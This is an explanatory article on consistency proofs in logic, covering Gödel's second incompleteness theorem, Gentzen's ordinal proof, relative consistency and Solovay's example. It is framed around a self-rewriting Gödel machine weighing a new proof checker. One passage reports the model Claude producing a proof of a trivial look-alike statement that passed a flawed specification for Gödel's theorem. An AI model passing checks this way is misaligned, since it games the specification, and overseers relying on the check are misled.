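# Relative and absolute consistency: when a formal system can accept a successor it cannot prove consistent

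## What is a formal system, and why can it not prove its own consistency?

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them, stated precisely enough that a computer can check every derivation. The system is consistent if no derivation ends in a contradiction. Logicians distinguish an absolute consistency proof, which relies on nothing that is in doubt, from a relative one, which shows that one system is consistent if another is. The distinction matters in practice for any program that acts only on what it can prove, because such a program may one day have to decide whether to replace the system it uses for its proofs.

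Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program of this sort, with one routine that interacts with its environment and another that searches for proofs. The second routine goes through pairs of candidate rewrites and proofs until it finds a proof that making the rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the code alone. The machine then executes the rewrite, which may change any part of its code, including the proof searcher.

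Suppose someone offers this machine a new proof checker, which might be a faster version of the old one or a stronger one, with extra axioms, that accepts proofs the old one rejects. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Re*, a message to a mailing list, argued that before switching, the machine must prove that if the new checker accepts a statement P, then P. Wei Dai, in the same exchange, thought the machine needed less than this. Since the purpose of a new prover is speed, he thought a proof that both accept the same theorems would be enough. That may be right for the faster checker, but it doesn't help with the stronger one, where the machine needs some assurance about the extra axioms. The minimum would be a proof that they never lead to a contradiction, and Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, announced in 1931, usually rules out even that. Agents that must prove things about their own actions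 have since faced the same problem, which Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, attribute to Löb's theorem, a close relative of Gödel's result.

### Axioms, rules and proofs

Robinson arithmetic, or Q, is a small example of a formal system. It has a symbol 0, a mark ′ for "the next number", and signs for addition, multiplication and equality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* lists seven axioms for it, including x + 0 = x and x + y′ = (x + y)′. These two axioms are enough to prove 1 + 1 = 2, which is written in Q as 0′ + 0′ = 0″. The second axiom gives 0′ + 0′ = (0′ + 0)′, and the first gives 0′ + 0 = 0′. Substituting equals for equals then yields 0′ + 0′ = 0″.

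A proof is a finite list like this one, in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. The most common rule is modus ponens, which derives B from A and "if A then B". The last line of a proof is a theorem. For proofs to be checked mechanically, a program must be able to tell whether any given formula is an axiom and whether any given step follows the rules. The list of assumptions can be very short. Coquand (2026), in *Auto formalisation of Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem in Binary Recursive Arithmetic*, works in a system with fourteen axiom schemes (patterns that each cover many axioms) and three rules: modus ponens, substitution of a term for a variable, and induction.

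Three systems matter most in what follows, and each is stronger than the one before.

- **Primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA)** has defining equations for every function that a program can compute using only loops whose number of rounds is known before they start. Its induction principle covers only formulas without "for all" or "there is". PRA can express that a calculation comes out a certain way on every input, and this is enough for reasoning about formulas and proofs as strings of symbols.
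- **Peano arithmetic (PA)** adds to Q an induction axiom for every formula in the language: if 0 has a property, and n′ has it whenever n does, then every number has it. That makes infinitely many axioms, but a program can recognise each one by its shape. PA can express any statement about whole numbers that one can build from addition, multiplication and quantifiers.
- **ZFC**, the usual set theory, can express practically everything in ordinary mathematics, with numbers as sets of a particular kind. Every theorem of PA becomes, after translation, a theorem of ZFC.

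### Consistency, models and soundness

A formal system is consistent if it does not prove a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every sentence, so an inconsistent system proves every sentence. A system is therefore consistent if there is at least one sentence it does not prove.

A model of a system is a collection of objects, with a meaning for each symbol, in which all the axioms are true. The intended, or standard, model of PA is the whole numbers with their usual addition and multiplication. Since the rules of logic never lead from truths to a falsehood, every theorem of a system is true in each of its models. No contradiction is true in any model, so a system that has a model is consistent. PA also has non-standard models, which contain the ordinary numbers followed by further objects that no numeral names. These models explain why some consistent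 systems behave oddly.

Soundness is a stronger condition than consistency. A system is sound if everything it proves is true, and for a sentence of arithmetic "true" means true of the ordinary whole numbers. A sound system is consistent because it cannot prove 0 = 1, which is false. Some consistent systems prove other false sentences, so they are not sound.

### How a proof becomes a number

PA has symbols for numbers and none for proofs, so it is not obvious how a sentence of PA could be about what PA proves. Gödel's device was to code formulas and proofs as numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* works through one standard scheme. Assign each symbol a number, say 1 to the symbol 0, 2 to the mark ′ and 5 to the equality sign. The formula 0 = 0 becomes the sequence 1, 5, 1. Use these as exponents of the first three primes and multiply:

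2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430.

A number has only one factorisation into primes, so decoding is just as mechanical. For instance, 18 is 2¹ × 3², which gives the sequence 1, 2 and so the string 0′, the numeral for one. A proof is a sequence of formulas, so it gets a code too. The choice of scheme doesn't really matter as long as a program can code and decode. Coquand, for example, uses nested pairs instead of primes.

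Checking a proof is now a calculation with numbers. For every formal system T there is an arithmetical formula Prf_T(x, y) that is true exactly when x is the code of a proof in T of the formula with code y. Put "there is an x such that" in front of it, and the result is the provability predicate Prov_T(y). With ⌜φ⌝ for the code of a sentence φ, the claim "T proves φ" becomes the arithmetical sentence Prov_T(⌜φ⌝). The consistency sentence follows at once:

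Con(T) is the sentence ¬Prov_T(⌜0 = 1⌝).

It is true exactly when no number codes a proof in T of 0 = 1.

All of this applies even if T is not a theory of numbers. The formula Prf_T describes how a proof-checking program behaves, and the program's inputs and outputs are strings, whatever they are supposed to be about. Con(ZFC) is therefore a sentence about whole numbers, and PA can express it without any vocabulary for sets, though this doesn't settle whether PA can prove it.

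Prov_T(⌜φ⌝) matches real provability when "there is an x" ranges over the ordinary numbers. *Standard provability predicate* points out that in a non-standard model, the same sentence can be true even though no ordinary number codes a proof of φ. The x that satisfies the formula is then one of the model's extra objects, which does not correspond to any finite list of lines.

### Σ1 and Π1 sentences

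Prov_T(⌜φ⌝) and Con(T) have different logical forms. A Σ1 sentence states that some number passes a mechanical check that always finishes, such as "Some odd number is the sum of its proper divisors." A Π1 sentence states that every number passes such a check, as in Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The negation of a Σ1 sentence is equivalent to a Π1 sentence, and vice versa. Prov_T(⌜φ⌝) is Σ1 because it states that some number codes a proof of φ in T. Con(T) is Π1 because it states that every number fails to code a proof of 0 = 1 in T.

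PA proves every true Σ1 sentence. If such a sentence is true, some number n passes the check it describes, and PA can reproduce this finite computation line by line from its axioms for addition and multiplication. From "n passes", PA then infers "some number passes". Even Q is strong enough for this. PA therefore refutes every false Π1 sentence, since a false one has a counterexample that PA can verify by computation. So if T is inconsistent, PA proves ¬Con(T), because the code of a proof of a contradiction in T is a counterexample to Con(T).

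Nothing comparable holds for true Π1 sentences. A search for an even number that breaks Goldbach's conjecture could run for ever without settling the matter, and so could a search for a contradiction in T. A proof of Con(T) would need a general argument that covers all numbers at once, and the second incompleteness theorem limits which systems can contain such an argument.

### The second incompleteness theorem

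Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, give the theorem in a sharp modern form, which they have checked by computer in the proof assistant Lean 4. Let T be a theory of arithmetic that meets three conditions:

- a mechanical test recognises the axioms of T;
- T contains at least Q together with induction for Σ1 formulas, which is in essence the strength of PRA;
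- T is consistent.

Then T does not prove Con(T). The theorem covers PA directly and, by way of the translation of arithmetic into sets, ZFC as well.

Gödel himself only outlined a proof. His 1931 paper promised the details in a sequel, and, as *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?* (2024) recounts, the sequel never came. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays published the first detailed proof in 1939, and Martin Löb later tidied up what it needs into three conditions on the provability predicate. Write □φ for Prov_T(⌜φ⌝). The conditions, for all sentences φ and ψ, are:

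1. If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
2. T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
3. T proves □φ → □□φ.

Condition 1 follows from the last few paragraphs, because if φ has a proof in T, then □φ is a true Σ1 sentence, and T proves every such sentence. Condition 2 reflects the fact that joining a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ and adding a line of modus ponens gives a proof of ψ. Condition 3 takes the most work, because it requires carrying out the argument for condition 1 inside T. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, puts this at about a dozen pages of tedious work and omits the details.

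The proof also needs a sentence G that is provably equivalent to its own unprovability, which can be constructed by ordinary substitution. For a formula with code n and one free variable, let d(n) be the code of the sentence obtained by replacing that variable with the numeral for n. A program can compute d, so T can describe it. The formula ¬Prov_T(d(x)) has a code, b. Replacing x with the numeral for b gives the sentence ¬Prov_T(d(b)), which we call G. By the definition of d, d(b) is the code of G, so T proves G ↔ ¬□G.

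If T is consistent, T does not prove G. Suppose it did. By condition 1 it would also prove □G, and by the equivalence it would prove ¬□G, which is a contradiction. This much is half of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. The second theorem comes from running the same short argument within T:

1. T proves G → (□G → ⊥), where ⊥ is the contradiction 0 = 1. This is one half of the equivalence.
2. By condition 1, T proves □(G → (□G → ⊥)).
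3. By condition 2, used twice, T proves □G → (□□G → □⊥).
4. By condition 3, T proves □G → □□G, and so it proves □G → □⊥.
5. Turned round, this reads ¬□⊥ → ¬□G. But ¬□⊥ is Con(T), and ¬□G is equivalent to G. So T proves Con(T) → G.

If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G by modus ponens. But a consistent T does not prove G, so it does not prove Con(T).

The argument depends on using the right provability predicate, which is easier to get wrong than one might think. Coquand had the language model Claude write a machine-checked proof of Gödel's theorem. In one attempt, the specification guaranteed that the function for enumerating theorems would list every theorem, but it did not rule out that the function also listed non-theorems. Claude found a very simple proof of a trivial statement that looked just like Gödel's theorem. The checker accepted the proof because it was a correct proof of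 that statement. The finished development runs to about 50,000 lines. When a program evaluates a possible replacement, it can rely on a formal proof about a checker only to the extent that the formula describes the checker correctly.

### What the theorem rules out

The first consequence of Gödel's theorem is that no consistent system it covers can prove the consistency of a system at least as strong as itself. Here S counts as at least as strong as T if a weak theory contained in T, such as PRA, proves "if S is consistent, then T is consistent". If T proved Con(S), it would also prove Con(T), and by Gödel's theorem it would then be inconsistent. For example, neither PA nor PRA proves Con(ZFC). Hilbert had hoped to secure all of mathematics by a consistency proof in some weak theory of finite strings, but this is impossible for a system like ZFC.

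The theorem restricts only proofs within T. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, mathematicians may still be able to prove T consistent by an argument from outside T, and for many theories they can. For example, ZFC proves Con(PA). But a machine that accepts only proofs in PA cannot use that argument, because its checker would reject it.

The second consequence is that a system's proof of its own consistency is no reason to trust the system. An inconsistent system proves every sentence in its language, including Con(T), so even without Gödel's theorem, a proof of Con(T) in T would be poor evidence that T is consistent. By the theorem, among systems that meet the other two conditions, exactly the inconsistent ones prove their own consistency. If a new proof checker of this kind came with a proof, in its own system, of its own consistency sentence, the machine would have conclusive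 grounds for rejecting the checker.

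## How does an absolute consistency proof differ from a relative one?

A system's proof of its own consistency is not evidence that the system is consistent, so any evidence must come from outside the system. The value of an outside proof depends on how readily one can accept its premises. Consistency proofs fall into three kinds according to how acceptable their premises are.

An absolute consistency proof derives Con(T) from premises that need no defence. An outright proof in a base theory B derives Con(T) from the axioms of B, so it is only as trustworthy as B. A conditional proof derives only the implication Con(S) → Con(T), in a weak theory such as PRA, and leaves open whether S is consistent.

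Authors use "relative" both for outright proofs in a base theory and for conditional proofs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program* describes results as relative to the methods of proof, which fits an outright proof. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (Chow, 2018) uses "relative consistency proof" for an argument that a contradiction in PA would lead to a contradiction in another system, which is conditional. A claim that T is "consistent relative to S" may therefore mean either that S proves Con(T) or that some weaker theory proves that T is consistent if S is.

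### Hilbert's search for an absolute proof

In 1899 David Hilbert showed that his axioms for geometry were consistent by interpreting them in the real plane, where a point is a pair of real numbers and a line is the set of pairs that satisfy a linear equation. A contradiction in geometry would then be a contradiction in analysis, the theory of the real numbers. But analysis needed a consistency proof too, and its favoured foundation relied on assumptions much like those behind the paradoxes of set theory. Hilbert concluded that analysis needed a direct proof, one that did not reduce it to another theory, and he made this the second of the 23 problems he presented in 1900. Máté's lecture slides, *Formalism, Hilbert's program*, label the consistency of geometry "relative" and the proof that arithmetic needs "direct (absolute)".

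Hilbert's first sketch of a direct consistency proof used induction, and in 1906 Henri Poincaré objected that this was circular. From 1921 Hilbert answered by restricting the methods of the consistency proof to "finitary" reasoning about concrete signs, such as the rows of strokes 1, 11 and 111. Anyone can see that 11 followed by 111 gives the same row as 111 followed by 11, without any theory of infinite sets. Formulas and proofs are also finite rows of signs, so the same kind of reasoning applies to them. Consistency is then the claim that any given row of formulas is not a derivation of a contradiction.

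Hilbert never said exactly which methods were finitary. William Tait has argued that they are those of PRA, and that they are beyond doubt because all non-trivial reasoning about numbers presupposes them. Charles Parsons accepts fewer methods and excludes even exponentiation, while Georg Kreisel's analysis goes as far as PA. So there is some disagreement even about which premises need no defence, though PRA is the usual choice.

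Ordinary propositional logic, with "not" and "if … then", has an absolute consistency proof. Each sentence letter has the value true or false, and the values of a longer formula's parts determine its value. A finite table shows that every axiom is true whatever values its letters have. If A and A → B are always true, then so is B, so modus ponens derives only formulas that are always true from the axioms. The formula ¬(A → A) is always false, so it has no proof. The proof works because the axioms are always true, the rules preserve this property, and a contradiction lacks it. Since a program can test any formula for this property, the argument is finitary.

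Hilbert wanted absolute consistency proofs for arithmetic, analysis and set theory. In 1928 he announced that Wilhelm Ackermann and John von Neumann had settled the consistency of number theory, and that the proof for analysis lacked only an elementary finiteness theorem. Gödel's second theorem showed that this was too optimistic. If PA is consistent, it cannot prove Con(PA), so no finitary proof of Con(PA) can use only methods that PA can formalise. Gödel at first left open whether some finitary methods might lie outside PA. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, logicians have agreed almost universally since about 1934 that PA can formalise every method that counted as finitary before Gödel's results. So there is no absolute consistency proof for all of mathematics in the sense Hilbert had in mind.

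### How ZFC proves that PA is consistent

ZFC proves Con(PA) outright. The proof works like the one for propositional logic, but the property it uses is truth in the whole numbers.

1. **Build the numbers.** Let 0 be the empty set ∅, and let n′ be n ∪ {n}, which adds n itself to the members of n. Then 1 is {∅} and 2 is {∅, {∅}}. The axiom of infinity provides a set that contains 0 and that contains n′ whenever it contains n. The smallest such set is ω, the set of whole numbers. ZFC then defines addition and multiplication on ω by the usual recursions.
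2. **Define truth.** An equation is true if both sides have the same value. The sentence ¬φ is true if φ is not, and φ → ψ is true unless φ is true and ψ is false. "For all x, φ(x)" is true if φ(n) is true for every n in ω. Each clause refers only to shorter formulas, so ZFC can combine the clauses into one definition that covers every formula of PA.
3. **Check the axioms.** Axioms such as x + 0 = x hold because of the way step 1 defines addition. For induction, take any formula φ and let A be the set of numbers for which φ is true. Suppose that 0 is in A, and that n′ is in A whenever n is. Since ω is the smallest set with these two features, A contains all of ω, so φ is true of every number. This one argument covers all the infinitely many induction axioms.
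4. **Carry truth along proofs.** If A and A → B are true, then B is true, and the other rules of logic also preserve truth. By induction on the number of lines, every line of every proof in PA is true.
5. **Conclude.** The set 0 has no members and the set 1 has one, so 0 = 1 is false. By step 4 it is not the last line of any proof in PA, and this is what Con(PA) states.

PA cannot carry out this argument because it cannot define truth for its own language, as step 2 requires. Such a definition would be a formula W(x) such that, for every sentence φ, PA proves W(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ. *The Unprovability of Consistency* derives from Löb's theorem that a consistent theory of this kind has no such formula. Without one, there is no property for the induction in step 4.

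Theories much weaker than ZFC can prove Con(PA). Second-order arithmetic, which adds sets of numbers to PA, proves it, and third-order arithmetic, which adds sets of those sets, proves the consistency of second-order arithmetic. But some assumption about infinite sets is needed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Independence and Large Cardinals* points out that if the axiom of infinity is removed from ZFC, the remaining theory and PA can each be translated into the other. If the remaining theory proved Con(PA), it would also prove its own consistency, so if it is consistent, it cannot prove Con(PA).

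### What this tells someone who doubts PA

Some mathematicians have doubted that PA is consistent. The Fields medalist Vladimir Voevodsky said in a 2010 lecture that he seriously suspected someone might find a contradiction in it. About a year later, Edward Nelson of Princeton announced a proof that even a small fragment of PRA was inconsistent. Daniel Tausk and Terence Tao independently found a fatal error, and Nelson withdrew the claim, but he continued to describe the consistency of PA as an open problem.

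By the ordinary standards of mathematics, the set-theoretic proof of Con(PA) establishes that PA is consistent. Chow finds it as rigorous as the usual way of showing that the axioms for an algebraic structure are consistent, which is to exhibit an example. But ZFC proves everything PA proves, so if PA is inconsistent, ZFC is too, and an inconsistent ZFC proves every statement, including Con(PA). A proof of Con(PA) in ZFC therefore exists whether or not PA is consistent, and its existence alone cannot settle the matter for someone who has no independent reason to trust ZFC.

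How much the proof achieves depends on why someone doubts that PA is consistent. Someone who finds the whole numbers perfectly clear, but has never considered whether the axioms of PA are consistent, learns from the proof that they are. Voevodsky, however, worried because a formula of PA can describe a property of numbers that no program can decide. If two proofs led to P and to ¬P, there might be no way to find out which holds. One may then wonder whether such a property is meaningful. Step 2 assumes that it is, for formulas with any number of alternating quantifiers ("for every x there is a y such that for every z …"), so the proof assumes what this kind of doubter disputes.

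The same pattern appears with stronger systems. *The Price of Mathematical Scepticism* (2021) observes that a finitist cannot use the short argument from truth for PA, while someone who accepts arbitrary functions on the real numbers can use it even for third-order arithmetic. Replacing truth with another notion does not help much. *Classical Logic without Bivalence* (2025) proves PA consistent using a relation of "support" that holds for every axiom of PA and fails for a contradiction. The paper does not claim that its methods are weaker or more secure than PA, and the proof uses ordinary induction on the whole numbers.

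Any consistency proof has to assume something, as Chow says, and this would be true even without Gödel's theorem. But a proof of Con(PA) need not assume all of PA. Gödel's theorem rules out a proof in any theory whose theorems all belong to PA, but it does not rule out a proof in a theory that replaces some of PA's axioms with another principle.

### Gentzen's proof

In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen published a proof of this kind. It uses PRA plus induction up to the ordinal ε₀, and does not use infinite sets or a definition of truth.

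Chow explains the idea with a game between a player and an adversary. The board contains some sentences of arithmetic in which negation signs appear only in front of equations. The player wins once the board contains a true equation or a true negated equation. At each turn, the player points to a sentence. If it has the form "φ or ψ", the player adds one of the two parts to the board. If it has the form "there is an x such that φ(x)", the player chooses a number n and adds φ(n). If it has the form "φ and ψ" or "for all x, φ(x)", the adversary chooses the part or the number, and the result replaces the sentence.

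Suppose the board holds "either p(x) = q(x) for all x, or p(x) ≠ q(x) for some x", where p and q are polynomials. The player adds both halves to the board, then points to the half about all x. The adversary picks a number n and replaces that half with p(n) = q(n). If this equation is true, the player wins. If it is false, the player turns to the other half, chooses the same n, and wins with p(n) ≠ q(n). The player only has to calculate with particular numbers, and does not need to know which half of the original sentence is true.

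Gentzen's method turns every proof in PA into a winning strategy for the sentence it proves. The sentence 0 = 1 has no winning strategy, because it is a false equation and allows no moves, so PA does not prove it. This argument has the same structure as the consistency proof for propositional logic, with the existence of a winning strategy in place of truth.

The hard part is to show that the strategies always reach a win after finitely many moves, and the proof uses ordinals to do this. The ordinals below ε₀ can be written as finite expressions built from 0 by addition and by raising ω to a power that is itself such an expression. Since ω⁰ is 1, they include the natural numbers. After these come ω, ω + 1, ω·2, ω², ω^ω and so on, and ε₀ is the first ordinal beyond every finite tower of powers of ω. A program can compare any two of the expressions. A step down from ω leads to some natural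 number n, from which at most n more steps are possible. The first step down from ω² leads to an ordinal of the form ω·k + m, where k and m are natural numbers. The whole descent from ω² can take any finite number of steps, depending on the choices along the way, but it always ends.

In Chow's version, the principle is that whenever a program produces a sequence of these ordinals that never increases, the sequence eventually stays the same. Everything else in Gentzen's proof goes through in PRA. Writing TI(ε₀) for the principle, PRA proves

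TI(ε₀) → Con(PA).

PA contains PRA, so if PA is consistent, it does not prove TI(ε₀). It does prove the corresponding principle for each individual ordinal below ε₀. The proof for a given ordinal builds on the proofs for less deeply nested expressions, so the proofs grow longer as the ordinals get larger. PA cannot combine these infinitely many proofs into one.

Whether this is an absolute proof depends on whether TI(ε₀) needs a defence. Gentzen called the induction "indisputable". He argued that it was a more complicated version of the same reasoning that shows every decreasing sequence of whole numbers must end. *From Boolean Valued Analysis to Quantum Set Theory* (2021) quotes a passage in which the group of mathematicians who wrote as Bourbaki found the proof less convincing than one that met Hilbert's conditions. They considered the certainty one could attach to it "essentially a matter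 of personal psychology for each mathematician".

Voevodsky rejected the principle, saying that Gentzen justified it only by calling it self-evident, when Gödel's theorem shows that the usual forms of induction cannot prove it. Chow replies that Gentzen did give an argument, and that the argument is not unusual by normal standards. He suspects that Voevodsky would accept a consistency proof for a system only if it used a strictly weaker system. If so, the objection applies to every consistency proof, not just Gentzen's. Chow gives more weight to two other objections, that the natural justifications of the principle seem to involve infinite sequences and that in general no program can compute the point at which a sequence settles. But anyone who rejects all such uncomputable mathematics also has to give up standard results such as the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem.

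Gentzen's proof that PA is consistent is not absolute on Hilbert's terms, because it uses transfinite induction up to ε₀. PA can formalise the finitary methods of the 1920s, but it does not prove this induction principle. Gentzen's proof does establish consistency outright in the base theory PRA + TI(ε₀). It should persuade someone who doubts that complicated formulas have a definite truth value but accepts that every descending sequence of ordinals below ε₀ ends. For that person, it is an advance on the proof in ZFC. Logicians have since found proofs of this type for much stronger systems, including a substantial part of ZFC. These proofs need larger ordinals, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that induction up to larger ordinals is harder to justify constructively.

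### Conditional proofs

A relative consistency proof requires much less trust than an absolute one, because it assumes only the axioms of a weak theory. The classic example is hyperbolic geometry, in which a line has many parallels through a given point outside it, whereas in Euclidean geometry it has exactly one. Poincaré modeled the hyperbolic plane inside a Euclidean circle, taking "point" to mean a point inside the circle and "line" to mean a diameter or an arc that meets the circle at right angles. Every axiom of hyperbolic geometry then becomes a theorem of Euclidean geometry. Any derivation of a contradiction from the hyperbolic axioms could therefore be translated, step by step, into a derivation of a contradiction from Euclid's, so hyperbolic geometry is consistent if Euclidean geometry is.

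This argument describes a mechanical procedure that turns one finite string of symbols into another, and shows that the procedure works. It doesn't require Euclid's axioms to be true, or even consistent. PRA can usually carry out such reasoning. Logicians call this kind of translation an interpretation of one theory in the other.

In 1938 Gödel found an interpretation that deals with the continuum hypothesis (CH), the statement that every infinite set of real numbers is either countable or as large as the set of all real numbers. Working in ZF, he defined a collection L of "constructible" sets in stages. The first stage, L₀, is empty. Each stage L_{α+1} contains only the subsets of L_α that a formula can define in terms of members of L_α. The stages continue through all the infinite ordinals, with each limit stage collecting everything before it, and L is the union of all the stages. The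 full universe of sets, by contrast, takes in every subset at each step, definable or not.

Now read every "for all sets" and "there is a set" as referring only to the sets in L. Gödel showed that under this reading the axioms of ZFC and CH all become theorems of ZF. The axiom of choice holds because one can put the constructible sets in order, first by the stage at which they appear and then by the formulas that define them. CH holds because every constructible set of whole numbers appears at a countable stage, and within L there are too few of these stages to produce more such sets than CH allows. A contradiction in ZFC + CH would therefore translate into a contradiction in ZF. In symbols, PRA proves

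Con(ZF) → Con(ZFC + CH).

Gödel's construction shows only that ZFC is consistent if ZF is, whereas for PA, a structure in which all the axioms are true gave an outright proof of consistency. That structure, ω, is a set, but L contains all the ordinals and is too large to be one. ZF can define truth in a structure that is a set, but it has no general definition of truth in L, so it can only prove the translated axioms one at a time. This is enough for the conditional result, because a derivation of a contradiction uses finitely many axioms. An outright proof would need a single statement that all of the infinitely many axioms hold in L, and a consistent ZF cannot prove Con(ZFC), since Con(ZFC) implies Con(ZF).

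The implication also holds in the other direction, because ZFC + CH includes all the axioms of ZF. Paul Cohen's method of forcing, introduced in 1963, gives the corresponding result for the negation of CH. Two theories are equiconsistent when a weak theory proves that each is consistent if the other is. So ZF, ZFC, ZFC + CH and ZFC + ¬CH are all equiconsistent, although the last two contradict each other.

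PA also has conditional consistency proofs. Gödel and Gentzen independently showed that PA is consistent if and only if Heyting arithmetic, which has the same axioms but lacks the law of excluded middle, is consistent. Harvey Friedman has announced, but not formally published, a proof for those who find PA's induction axioms unnaturally strong. He adds to a weak base theory the statement that every bounded infinite sequence of fractions has a subsequence whose terms get arbitrarily close together. If the resulting theory is consistent, so is PA. The added statement is familiar from ordinary mathematics, so Friedman argues that anyone who trusts ordinary mathematics to be consistent should also trust PA.

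### An outright proof gives a conditional one

If S proves Con(T), then PRA proves Con(S) → Con(T). This holds whenever S contains PRA and a program can recognise the axioms of S and of T. The proof relies on ¬Con(T) being a Σ1 sentence.

1. S proves Con(T). PRA can check this particular proof line by line, so PRA proves Prov_S(⌜Con(T)⌝).
2. PRA proves ¬Con(T) → Prov_S(⌜¬Con(T)⌝). If some number codes a contradiction in T, then S can verify this by computation, and PRA can prove this general fact about S.
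3. From these two lines, PRA proves ¬Con(T) → Prov_S(⌜0 = 1⌝), since S would prove both Con(T) and its negation.
4. Turned round, this is Con(S) → Con(T).

ZFC proves Con(PA), so PRA proves Con(ZFC) → Con(PA). This may be useful to someone who doesn't believe in infinite sets. They can conclude that PA is consistent without accepting the axiom of infinity as true, if they accept PRA and think that ZFC contains no contradiction, perhaps because mathematicians have used it for so long without finding one.

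A relative consistency proof can exist where the corresponding absolute proof does not. PRA trivially proves Con(PA) → Con(PA), but if PA is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA). In a less trivial example, the constructible sets are used to show in PRA that Con(ZF) → Con(ZFC + CH). If ZF proved Con(ZFC + CH), it would also prove Con(ZF) and so be inconsistent. Relative proofs are therefore relevant to a program that cannot prove its own system consistent.

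### Why conditional proofs cannot gain strength

Conditional proofs also rank systems by consistency strength. T is stronger than S if a weak theory proves Con(T) → Con(S) but not Con(S) → Con(T). By definition, then, a conditional proof of Con(S) → Con(T) shows that T is no stronger than S. Gödel's theorem shows that stronger systems exist and identifies a large class of them.

Suppose T is consistent, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies to it, and it proves Con(S). Then no base theory contained in T proves Con(S) → Con(T). If one did, T would prove its own consistency, which the theorem rules out.

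The simplest case is PA + Con(PA), which has the consistency of PA as an additional axiom. It proves Con(PA) in one line. If it is consistent, then neither PRA nor PA proves

Con(PA) → Con(PA + Con(PA)),

and PA + Con(PA) doesn't prove it either. This may seem odd, because the new axiom only states the condition on the left of the arrow. But PA + Con(PA) is inconsistent exactly when PA proves ¬Con(PA). To exclude that, one has to know that PA does not prove this particular sentence, and a system can be consistent and still prove something false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly uses a stronger assumption to show that PA does not prove ¬Con(PA), namely that every Σ1 sentence PA proves is true.

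The theorem applies only to base theories contained in T. ZFC proves outright that PA + Con(PA) is consistent, because it proves that all the axioms of PA + Con(PA) are true in ω. Relying on this proof requires trusting ZFC.

Gentzen's base theory, PRA + TI(ε₀), is another example. It does not contain PA, because it lacks induction for complicated formulas, and PA does not contain it. But it contains PRA and proves Con(PA). So if it is consistent, PRA does not prove that Con(PA) implies the theory's consistency, and the theory has greater consistency strength than PA. Gentzen avoided assuming all of PA, but he still assumed a theory that is stronger in this sense.

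In set theory the standard example is an inaccessible cardinal, an uncountable size κ that one cannot reach from below by taking the set of all subsets of a smaller set or by combining fewer than κ sets that are each smaller than κ. If such a cardinal exists, the sets that appear in the universe before stage κ form a structure V_κ in which all the axioms of ZFC are true. Unlike L, V_κ is a set, so ZFC plus an inaccessible cardinal can define truth in V_κ and prove Con(ZFC) by the five-step argument that ZFC uses for PA, with V_κ in place of ω. If this larger theory is consistent, no theory contained in it, including ZFC, can prove that the consistency of ZFC implies the consistency of the larger theory. An agent that works in ZFC will then never find such a proof.

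It isn't always obvious whether an axiom adds consistency strength. CH concerns the sizes of sets of real numbers and adds none. PM is the statement that every projective set has a well-defined length in a certain technical sense, where the projective sets are a broad class of sets of real numbers that formulas can define. PM doesn't mention large cardinals or proofs, and for a long time set theorists made little progress on either statement. In 1984, Saharon Shelah showed that ZFC + PM implies the consistency of ZFC. The theorem above therefore rules out a conditional proof from ZFC, and ZFC + PM has the same strength as ZFC plus an inaccessible cardinal. The negation of PM adds no strength, because PM is false in L.

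Logicians can construct artificial theories that are incomparable in strength, and can construct a third theory between any theory and a stronger one. The theories that arise naturally in mathematics seem to be ordered much more simply. *Nonlinearity and illfoundedness in the hierarchy of large cardinal consistency strength* (2022) quotes a conjecture by John Steel that of any two natural extensions of ZFC, one is at least as strong as the other. Steel calls the conjecture vague because nobody has a precise definition of "natural". If he is right, the natural candidates for replacing ZFC lie on a single scale of strength. An agent can use a conditional proof to move to a system at the same level or a lower one, but never to a higher one.

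## Does a consistent system prove only true things?

An agent that relies on a conditional proof can adopt a system that is consistent if and only if its present one is, but proves false sentences about whole numbers. Solovay (2004), in *PA is consistent*, gave an example in reply to an exercise, posed on a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, about whether a consistent theory can prove a false sentence. The example is PA + ¬Con(PA), which is PA with the additional axiom that PA is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, this axiom is false, and the theory proves it in one line.

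The theory is nevertheless consistent if PA is:

1. Suppose PA + ¬Con(PA) proves 0 = 1.
2. Then PA alone proves ¬Con(PA) → 0 = 1.
3. PA also proves that 0 ≠ 1, so it proves Con(PA).
4. By Gödel's second theorem, PA is then inconsistent.

PRA can formalise this argument, so it proves Con(PA) → Con(PA + ¬Con(PA)). The reverse implication is trivial because the larger theory contains PA. PA + ¬Con(PA) is therefore equiconsistent with PA, just as ZFC + CH is equiconsistent with ZF. PRA thus proves that if PA is consistent, it remains so when the false axiom ¬Con(PA) is added, but it cannot prove the same for the true axiom Con(PA) if PA + Con(PA) is consistent.

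Solovay expected that someone who doubts PA would find the example unconvincing, and suggested replacing PA with Robinson's Q. The whole argument then works in PRA, which can prove that Q is consistent. So Q + ¬Con(Q) has a consistency proof that most logicians would count as finitary, but the system still proves a false sentence. Even an absolute consistency proof does not show that a system's theorems are true.

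### What the models look like

By Gödel's completeness theorem, every consistent theory has a model. Therefore, if PA is consistent, PA + ¬Con(PA) has a model M, and some element p of M satisfies the formula "x codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA". For each ordinary number n, PA proves by computation that n does not code such a proof, so p is not an ordinary number. PA also proves that the only numbers up to n are 0, 1, …, n, so p must be larger than every ordinary number. Its predecessor p − 1 is also larger than every ordinary number, as is p − 2, and so on downwards without end.

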